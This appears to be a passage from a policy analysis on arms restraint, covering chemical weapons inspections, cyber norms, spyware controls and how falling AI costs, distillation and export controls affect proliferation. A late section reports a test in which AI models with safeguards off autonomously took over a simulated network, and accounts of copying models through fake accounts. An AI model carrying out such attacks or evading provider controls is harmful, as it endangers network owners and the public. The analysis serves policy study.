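A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. The country under inspection can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, putting away papers or limiting inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice. If it does, it must try to answer the suspicion another way.

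This was weaker than the "any time, anywhere" inspections that Washington had once demanded. After Moscow accepted the idea in 1987, American officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret US sites, and as late as 1990 they had no detailed position on how challenge inspections should work. The Heritage Foundation thought that Bush's 1991 pledge and the retreat on inspections together put the talks on the "fast track".

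Critics said that inspectors would never catch a determined cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* pointed out that ingredients for chemical weapons would remain on sale because they are also used to make fertilisers and pesticides. That is true, but an army needs a lot of gas to affect a battle, and large stocks are harder to hide than a few flasks of germs. A country with good protective equipment and superior conventional forces can also tolerate the risk that inspectors will miss a small stock.

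The American chemical industry's main trade association helped design the inspections and supported the treaty, unlike the drug industry's association, which Meselson blames for the failure of the biological protocol. The safeguards for trade secrets helped. Companies also had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the convention restricts trade with non-members, a measure Bush had proposed to punish countries that stayed out. By 1996 the United States risked becoming one of those countries. The director of the US arms control agency, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, warned that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in sales".

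The Senate had planned to vote in September 1996, but the treaty's opponents forced a postponement. They included Cheney, who had stopped production of binary weapons six years earlier. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force.

### Compliance since 1997

The Army had expected to destroy its stockpile by 2004 but did not finish until July 2023, partly because people living near the depots objected to incinerators. Russia had finished in 2017. Once the Army had finished, the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The treaty has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

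In Poor Toulabi's data, members were about 90 per cent less likely than other countries to start pursuing chemical weapons. Some of that difference must come from which countries join, because a government that wants chemical weapons has a good reason to stay out.

Before the war in Syria, many people thought only non-state actors were still likely to use chemical weapons, according to a review published by ISSF. After its germ weapons failed, Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The Islamic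 State group also made and used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq.

Russia had certified that its stockpile was gone, but Western governments say it used nerve agents to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Washington has also accused it of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Yet by the end of 2024 no member had ever demanded a challenge inspection of Russia, Syria or any other country.

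The convention has worked best against large stockpiles, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It can do much less about chlorine, which Syria dropped from helicopters in improvised bombs. Countries need chlorine to treat drinking water, so no export control could have kept it from the Syrian government.

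## Cyber operations: limits on targets and markets, not on possession

Inspectors could watch the United States destroy its chemical shells, but no comparable stockpile of cyber weapons exists. Cyber operations, meaning hacking into computers to spy on their owners or do damage, rely mostly on skilled people, software that anyone can copy, and knowledge of other people's networks. The United States is the leading power in both senses, with the most military power overall and, as far as outsiders can tell, the most capable hackers.

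The United States has never offered to give up its offensive cyber tools, and no treaty obliges any country to do so. Since about 2015 it has accepted non-binding limits on what governments may attack and on stealing secrets for commercial gain, and it has restricted its dealings with some spyware companies. This is only a partial case of restraint. American officials worried about hacking tools spreading, but they mostly responded by restricting targets and sellers while building more tools of their own.

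### From a Russian proposal to eleven norms

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN secretary-general about "information weapons" whose effects might compare with those of weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist Max Smeets says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that Moscow was also thinking about domestic terrorism. Russia's first draft resolution raised the possibility of banning the most dangerous such weapons, but the version the General Assembly adopted that December only asked governments for their views.

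Washington answered in 1999 that general principles would be premature and that it would rather work on computer crime. American officials suspected that Moscow wanted to hold back a field in which the United States was ahead, and to give governments an excuse for controlling what people read online. From 2005 to 2008 the United States voted against Russia's annual resolution. A leader that expects its lead to last would probably behave this way.

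The Obama administration dropped this opposition in 2009. It worked through small UN groups of government experts, which included Russia and China and could report only by consensus. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary peacetime norms, several of which the United States had proposed. That September, President Obama and President Xi Jinping made a separate pledge about commercial theft.

| Step | What it limited | What stayed allowed | Was diffusion a stated reason? |
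|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, 1998 | Nothing | Everything | Partly. It mentions misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| UN expert report, 2013 | Operations that break existing international law, including through proxies | Building and keeping tools; most spying | Partly. The experts warned that advanced tools could spread and lead governments to blame the wrong country |
| UN expert report, 2015 | Unlawful damage to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and attacks on emergency response teams | Building and keeping tools; most spying; lawful use in war | Yes. One norm asks states to try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
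| Obama–Xi pledge, 2015 | Stealing business secrets to help one's own companies | Stealing secrets for national security | No. The complaint was about China |

The harm from each new holder of a weapon, h, also includes the added difficulty of working out who carried out an attack. A victim has a fair chance of identifying the attacker if only three countries could have done it, but if fifty could have, it may retaliate against the wrong country or not at all. The norm on spread did little to reduce the number of holders, because it is a single sentence with no list of tools and no rules on exports.

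Governments still disagree about how much the 2013 report limited. Most hostile cyber operations by governments do too little damage to count as an armed attack, so the main rule they might break is a general duty to respect other countries' sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by international lawyers, treats this duty as a binding rule for cyber operations. In the Hoover Institution paper *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, and Alex Loomis doubt that international law contains such a rule. If they are right, international law still permits much government hacking.

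The United States had itself earlier prepared the kind of attack that the 2015 norm on infrastructure concerned. It had used the Stuxnet program, allegedly with Israel, to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. According to Smeets, it then drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus to damage Iran's infrastructure much more widely if nuclear talks failed. It never carried out the plan.

The talks at the UN have continued, with interruptions. A group of experts failed to agree in 2017. A working group open to all members met from 2021 to 2025 (Lopez Conte, 2026, *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*). The group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent forum, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. It held its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026.

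UNIDIR's summary of the talks, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, lists ransomware, commercial hacking tools and AI among the main concerns at that meeting. Delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described how AI makes hacking easier for actors with few resources. So diffusion is now a common topic at the UN. Governments also argued about which outside organisations could attend and who should choose the heads of the forum's two working groups. Those groups will discuss threats to infrastructure and how to help countries protect themselves, but neither has the job of limiting the tools that governments own.

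### The pledge on business secrets

American companies had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing their designs and negotiating plans to help Chinese firms. Fortune (2017) reports that China had stolen intellectual property extensively. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, and in April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury the power to impose sanctions for such theft. On 25 September 2015, with sanctions apparently close, Obama and Xi each promised that their government would not conduct or knowingly support theft of this kind. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so by its own account it was giving up nothing.

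Ordinary spying was still acceptable to both sides. That same year, the US government discovered that Chinese hackers had taken personnel records on more than 20 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have done the same given the chance. The Dispatch quotes him as an example of American officials accepting espionage as normal.

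At first China seemed to be keeping the pledge. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it linked to China. It reported in June 2016 that their successful intrusions in the United States and 25 other countries had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. However, another security company, CrowdStrike, said that Chinese hackers had tried to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day.

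The pledge does not easily explain the fall, since FireEye's figures began to drop in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. The charges against the five officers may have contributed, since they came at about the time the drop began and showed that the United States could identify individual hackers. The threat of sanctions may have prolonged the fall.

Changes inside China could also explain the fall. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private customers. Some of the work then seems to have passed to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at hiding. If so, part of the apparent fall was hacking that FireEye could no longer see.

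By November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) was saying that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign of theft from companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. At most, the pledge probably reinforced a decline that had already begun, and the effect lasted two or three years.

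The pledge is also weak evidence for the diffusion explanation, because China already had the capability and the United States was trying to change how its main rival used it.

### The leaked American tools

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and two other governments soon used it.

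North Korean hackers used it that May in WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, but earned the hackers very little. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which displayed a fake ransom demand and destroyed data. They targeted Ukraine, but the program spread worldwide and badly hurt the American companies Merck and FedEx and even some organisations in Russia. An American official later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

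Smeets thinks both attacks would probably have spread much less without the leaked tools. North Korea and Russia already had hackers, so the leak did not increase the number of states able to attack. The leak let each state do more harm than it could have with its own tools, which raised h rather than n_d, the number of holders if the leader keeps developing.

A leading power can also lose control of a cyber tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an American attack. Stuxnet also spread well beyond the Iranian plant and infected computers in the United States. It did not damage them, but cleaning them up was expensive.

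A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is an imperfect comparison, because a stolen hacking tool can stop working. Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw in March 2017, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. The tool was useless against computers that had the patch, although many did not.

The leading power can tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its product, which protects everyone and takes the tool away from every holder at once, including the leading power. It has no such option with nuclear weapons. Smeets points out that the most powerful flaws are the hardest to give up for the same reason they are the most dangerous to leave unrepaired. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to keep a flaw or disclose it. Each disclosure gives up one capability, but the government still decides case by case and in secret.

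### More operations after 2018

The year after WannaCry and NotPetya, the United States made it easier to use its own cyber tools. The Defense Department adopted a policy, called "defend forward", of disrupting hostile activity at its source before it reached American networks. The military's Cyber Command called its version "persistent engagement". Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* treats the two together as American policy.

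An operation like Stuxnet had previously needed the president's approval. In August 2018, President Trump replaced the rules and let military commanders approve more operations themselves. That November, at the time of the American congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

Officials argued that rivals were stealing secrets and interfering in elections in ways that did not amount to war, and that American caution had let them. In the inequality, a rival that will not hold back raises G, the leader's gain from developing the weapon, because the leader loses more by holding back itself. The leak had given Washington good reason to worry about its own tools, but Washington responded mainly to what Russia and China were doing.

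In 2026 the government went further when a presidential memorandum of 12 August ordered the creation of a private-sector hacking programme (Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department would oversee vetted companies acting against foreign criminal groups (Robles, 2026, *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals*). The companies could sabotage these groups as well as spy on them, but the memorandum gives few details, according to Larson (2026, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*).

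If the programme goes ahead, the leading power will deliberately increase the number of organisations that carry out attacks. A government that mainly feared diffusion would be unlikely to do this unless it thought criminals already had all the tools they needed.

### Spyware, the closest match

Commercial spyware fits the diffusion explanation better than anything else in this field. Its makers sell governments the ability to read what is on someone's phone. The buyer needs money and usually the approval of the seller's government, but very little skill.

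France's foreign ministry openly gives the spread of hacking tools as the reason for new rules. It says that only a few specialised agencies once had these abilities, but that anybody can now buy a tool "off the shelf" and break into a phone unnoticed (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware market. In October 2026 Apple warned spyware victims in 99 countries (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*).

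The United States first acted against particular sellers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on a trade blacklist. American firms would need a licence to supply them and could expect a refusal, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

In March 2023 President Biden issued an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Officials said at the time that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American officials overseas. So spyware was already harming the leading power, and the order would deprive spyware makers of a rich customer. An agency may still use a product if it certifies that the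 risks are acceptable, and the order does not apply to tools the government makes itself.

The order left much to the judgement of each administration. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company. The Biden administration stopped work on it a week after news of the contract came out, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025 and closed it in January 2026.

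On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director told members of Congress that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He certified that this complied with Biden's order, but did not name the tool. CyberScoop's *House Dems decry confirmed ICE usage of Paragon spyware* took the tool to be Paragon's. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon, but would not say whether ICE was using another company's spyware, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

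The order still had some force in spring 2026, since an official felt the need to certify that he was following it. But the government was enforcing its policy less strictly. In December 2025 the Treasury had also lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware seller. Israeli media reported in late 2024 that an American private equity firm had bought Paragon, and a government that distrusts foreign sellers may be more relaxed about American ones.

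In February 2024, Britain and France started an international effort called the Pall Mall Process with a declaration against the "proliferation and irresponsible use" of commercial hacking tools. The declaration also recognised a need for legitimate development and use of these tools (UK government, *The Pall Mall Process*, 2025). A voluntary code for governments followed in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it.

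On 11 November 2026 the participants adopted guidelines under which companies should vet their customers, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, and only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaigners had wanted stronger measures, such as a compulsory way to switch off a customer's software remotely. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that governments have no clear way to track what each is doing to carry out the commitments. She also said that an earlier draft put more weight on national security and the spread of the tools, and that the final version better balances these with human rights.

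In the terms used earlier, this is denial by a group of friendly governments. It is more like the 1960 campaign to keep gas centrifuges secret than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither Russia nor China has joined. Some participants have complained that Britain and France are restricting other countries' access while promoting their own spyware companies. France, which worried in 1974 about looking like part of a cartel of nuclear haves, is now open to a similar accusation.

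American policy towards spyware fits the inequality fairly well. The United States builds excellent tools of its own, so it loses little by refusing to buy from companies it distrusts. Restrictions may also make a difference, because most buyers cannot make the product themselves. But voluntary guidelines, though they take very little effort to enforce, will probably stop very few buyers.

### How hard is it to build a cyber force?

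Smeets argues that governments find cyber operations much harder than the news suggests. In his book *No Shortcuts*, he lists five things they need: people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important and exploits perhaps the least, since most operations use flaws that manufacturers already know about. According to Nakayama's (2023) review of the book, Smeets finds that many countries claim to have military cyber forces but few use them much. The active ones include China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

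One reason is that many forces get no practice. German and Dutch law requires a mandate from parliament before the military can attack, and without peacetime work it is hard to train or keep good hackers. Smeets says that the Dutch cyber command has never deployed on its own. Some European governments have spent a few million on practice networks, while the US Army has been investing about a billion. Armies also like routine, which can clash with the improvisation that hacking needs. In Horowitz's terms, a cyber force requires a lot of organisational capital.

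Even experienced forces can fail. Russia had attacked Ukraine's power grid before the full invasion of 2022, but an attempt that April did not cut the power. Another attack in October did, according to the security company Mandiant. Building Stuxnet took a team that included nuclear specialists, who rebuilt part of the Iranian plant to test the program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found something similar with biological weapons, where skilled teams mattered more than recipes.

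But Smeets is talking about precise attacks, which must have a particular effect at a particular time. He thinks indiscriminate ones are quite easy. He compares an indiscriminate attack to stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street, and a precise one to stealing a handbag from a particular moving car at two o'clock. NotPetya shows how much damage an indiscriminate attack can do.

His distinction helps explain why governments restrict sales rather than possession. In the earlier example with invented numbers, restraint benefited the leader only in the middle stage, when it could still withhold something others needed. Precise attacks on infrastructure are still expensive and few actors can carry them out, so an agreement would prevent little spread. Crude attacks are already very cheap, so an agreement among governments would come too late. Spyware is in the middle stage because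 it is hard to make but easy to buy.

Smeets admits that the evidence for his view is limited. He has never had a security clearance, and former officials sometimes tell him that secret plans would have changed his conclusions. Security companies publish little about Western hackers, partly because those hackers seldom attack the companies' customers. His evidence also comes mostly from a time when all five ingredients depended on scarce human specialists, and AI models can now do some of those specialists' work.

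### Can anyone verify a limit on hacking?

Goldsmith gave three reasons in 2011 for doubting that governments could agree on a useful cybersecurity treaty. Their interests clash, because they disagree about whether and how far to regulate electronic communications. The United States would have to accept deep limits on its own activities to get anything in return. And no government could verify that the others were complying. The summary published by the Hoover Institution calls the verification problems "debilitating".

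The third problem is worse for hacking tools than for chemical shells. *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* (2015) quotes Goldsmith explaining that states guard these weapons closely because anyone who knows about one can build a defence against it. An inspector who saw the American arsenal could therefore make much of it useless. Inspectors would also have to search ordinary computers, including those of private companies, for software that its owner could copy elsewhere in seconds.

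An agreement can still matter without verification. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention expresses a norm of acceptable conduct even though it has no provision for verification. Members must at least keep their public statements consistent with the treaty. But the Soviet Union cheated anyway, and the United States relies on hacking far more than it ever relied on germ weapons.

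The record since 2011 suggests that Goldsmith's objection is stronger against some limits than others. After the Obama–Xi pledge, private companies could count at least some Chinese intrusions, a rough form of verification. But they could not easily tell whether a stolen design went to a Chinese company or stayed with an intelligence agency, and the pledge depended on that difference. Limits on spyware sellers are easier to check because a company has owners, staff and export licences, and because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have confirmed infections on the phones of particular journalists and activists.

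Goldsmith later came to favour a kind of mutual restraint. In *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities*, he and Stuart Russell ask whether the digital systems that made the United States powerful have become a weakness, as Rome's roads did when the Goths marched along them. The more a country depends on its networks, the more it has to lose from foreign hackers, so the United States has a high h. The EastWest Institute quotes Goldsmith as advocating that the United States restrain itself "in its activities in foreign networks" if its adversaries do the same in American ones.

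Such a deal might not need inspectors, because each side could watch its own networks and resume its operations if the other cheated. But a side that detects no intrusions may have missed them. The United States would also have to give up some of the spying that Clapper took for granted, which no American administration has offered to do.

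## How fast frontier AI becomes cheap, and how long controls can hold

Frontier AI models, like spyware, may still be at the stage where restraint can keep a capability from others, because so few companies can build them. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the models become cheap and how far governments can slow their spread.

### Three costs that move differently

Training a new frontier model costs more every year, while reproducing an already demonstrated capability or running an existing model costs less.

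The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI. The paper puts the cost of an individual training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of one to three billion per model for late 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that spending pays for serving customers, but few organisations could afford even the training.

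The second cost is what a newcomer pays to reach a level the leaders have already passed. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Such costs fall partly because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing.

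Researchers disagree widely about the speed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The top figure matches the title of an online post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which gives several reasons why some of its own estimates may be too high. The table applies both rates to a hypothetical model that costs $500 million to train, assuming that the price of computing stays the same.

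| Time after the first model | Cost if it falls 3-fold a year | Cost if it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 year | $167 million | $8.3 million |
| 2 years | $56 million | $140,000 |
| 3 years | $19 million | $2,300 |

After two years, only governments and large companies could afford the model at the slow rate, while a small business could afford it at the fast rate. Both columns leave out the salaries of skilled staff and the cost of failed experiments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on germ weapons suggests that such omissions can matter a great deal.

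The third cost is running the model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They report that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year, which they estimate is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries.

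Their example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 700-fold. A steady 13-fold annual fall would have cut the cost less than 50-fold over the same period, so this example is well above the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Even a 5-fold annual fall would cut the price to less than a hundredth of its starting level in three years.

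AI can already do some dangerous work at low cost. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. But nobody was defending it during the attack, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

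An ordinary customer could not simply buy this attack for $168, because OpenAI keeps the models' weights and sells access with safeguards on. But for anyone who obtained such a model without safeguards, cost would hardly be an obstacle, and the shortage of specialists that Smeets describes would matter much less.

### Why old capabilities are the harder ones to control

Open-weight models show how soon an ability spreads beyond its developer. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Larger open models can be closer. By August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as powerful as Anthropic's Fable, according to an opinion piece in Palladium. Test scores may understate the lag, since a small company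 can tune its model for well-known tests. If the same lag held for hacking, though, people could be running something like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by late 2027.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that frontier models also get cheaper to run at any given level of capability, so customers have less reason to switch to open ones. This is a good argument about market share, but it doesn't address a government's fear of misuse, since a criminal may want an open model precisely because no company monitors its use.

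Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can watch the most advanced systems by concentrating on the few developers with the largest budgets. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid or making smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper and more widely available however expensive it was at first. As an indication of how fast this happens, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

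Leicht argues in *cut off* that countries competing with one another, and defenders facing well-equipped attackers, still need the best AI available, which keeps getting more expensive. For non-state actors, the relevant cost is that of older capabilities, which is falling. The United States could therefore keep its lead over China while losing control of what a terrorist group can do with last year's models.

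### Distillation and published weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they usually forbid competitors from doing so.

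AI models first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and then their developers train them to follow instructions and solve problems. CNAS (2026), a think tank, explains that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can help at different points in this process. The copier still has to get chips and build a model good enough to learn from those answers.

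War on the Rocks reports that by February 2026 Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot, which used hundreds of fake accounts. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had carried out the largest such copying campaign yet. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in accusing them. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from copying.

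Distillation complicates claims that training is cheap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported a training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says this apparent efficiency looks much less clear a year later. If R1 was trained partly on the outputs of American models, the $6 million leaves out what American companies spent to develop those models.

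The copier's low cost then depends on someone else's expensive model. Each new model an American company sells to the public may therefore raise n_d, the number of other holders if the leader keeps developing. The company can check its customers more carefully or block suspicious accounts, but it has to let people use the model to earn money from it.

Published weights spread even more easily. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares them with the small drones used in Ukraine. Drones gave a weaker army new ways to find and hit targets, but armies still have to manufacture, transport and repair them, whereas anyone can send a copy of the weights across the world and keep the original.

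The same paper examines who would be delayed if a developer kept its weights private. A rich state can probably build or buy a substitute, so the delay falls mainly on those who can't, including terrorists, whom the leading power most wants to delay, and small hospitals and firms that would use the model to defend themselves. If another country publishes an equally good model, the delay ends for everyone.

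The US government ran into this limit in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality. Anthropic could do this because it controlled the computers that held the weights, but the US government had no equivalent way to switch off Kimi K3.

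### A RAND framework for how controls fail

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by RAND, asks what happens to a fixed control as the cost of a capability falls. Each actor weighs the capability's value against the cost of getting it, so as the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. The government is willing to let some of them have it but must stop the rest.

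As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the government accepts five holders and can stop at most 500 others, and the cost falls tenfold a year.

| Year | Cost of acquiring the capability | Actors who would pay it | Actors the government must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | $100 million | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | $10 million | 300 | 295 |
| 3 | $1 million | 2,000 | 1,995 |

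The control holds for two years and fails in the third, even though the government has not relaxed it. But Sytsma finds that such a regime breaks down only when several conditions are met at once, and that policy can influence most of them.

One response is to make the capability more expensive to acquire, for instance by restricting chip exports or access to rented computing. This deters actors who were only just willing to pay. If a control doubles a $100 million cost, it deters a buyer who values the capability at $150 million, but not a state that values it at $1 billion.

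A control also gains a limited amount of time. If it multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the delay in years is log k ÷ log r. In the example, where the cost falls tenfold a year, doubling the cost gains a little less than four months, and gaining a full year would require making the capability ten times as expensive. If the cost fell only threefold a year, doubling it would gain about seven and a half months.

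The Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), had already found that export controls could not completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but could gain time for other efforts by making a weapons programme harder and more expensive. Union Carbide's estimates for the gas centrifuge had implied a delay of two or three years. The same effort may gain less time with AI because the underlying cost falls much faster.

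Another response is to make enforcement cheaper. If the government in the example could stop 2,000 actors for what it now spends on 500, the control would last through the third year. Checking a few chip factories or cloud companies costs much less than watching thousands of buyers, which is one reason a concentrated supply chain is valuable to anyone who wants to control AI.

Enforcement may get harder as costs fall, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, identifies two trends. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so the legal limit on computing has to keep falling. Better chips and training across distant machines also let people fit the same computing into smaller buildings or spread it over consumer hardware. The paper expects the search for hidden computing to fail first as the limit falls. E, the cost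 of enforcing restraint, would therefore rise.

Sytsma recommends using the time gained to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become common. For biological weapons, they could include made-to-order DNA and a team with laboratory skills. Governments already restrict sales of thionyl chloride and similar ingredients for chemical weapons. Hacking requires fewer such inputs, and an attacker may need only a computer and a connection. Defenders would therefore have to use the time to repair software and protect networks instead.

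The table counts every actor equally, so the framework gives little indication of which ones are dangerous. But keeping a capability from a few dangerous groups can be worthwhile even after wider control has failed. The framework is most useful for showing that a control that works today may need strengthening every year just to stay as effective.

### Why a pause between rivals may also run out of time

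Sytsma is concerned with keeping a capability from many outsiders. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) instead considers the two leading AI powers agreeing to pause, with each worried that the other will secretly continue. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of ideas to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

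Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating late has more computing power than one that cheats from the beginning, and it catches up faster. After both countries have complied for 24 months, the gap between their models is unchanged, but the follower could close it in less than six months by cheating.

Gan asks how much monitoring it takes to make cheating a bad bet. In the example, a successful pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time it resumes its own programme, and the cheat is back in the race with 1.0. Let q be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay when

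3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least about 32 per cent. The inspectors must reach that chance before the follower catches up. When they have 12 months, they can work slowly and fairly cheaply. When they have six, they must find cheating at twice the rate, and in Gan's game that costs twice as much.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | What the pause is worth after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
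|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. By month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubled, neither country would join. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months.

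The agreement is harder to sustain if the follower has as much computing as the leader. A follower that starts six months behind can then catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. China now has less computing than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. In Gan's game, restricting chips and preventing distillation both make a later agreement easier to sustain. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

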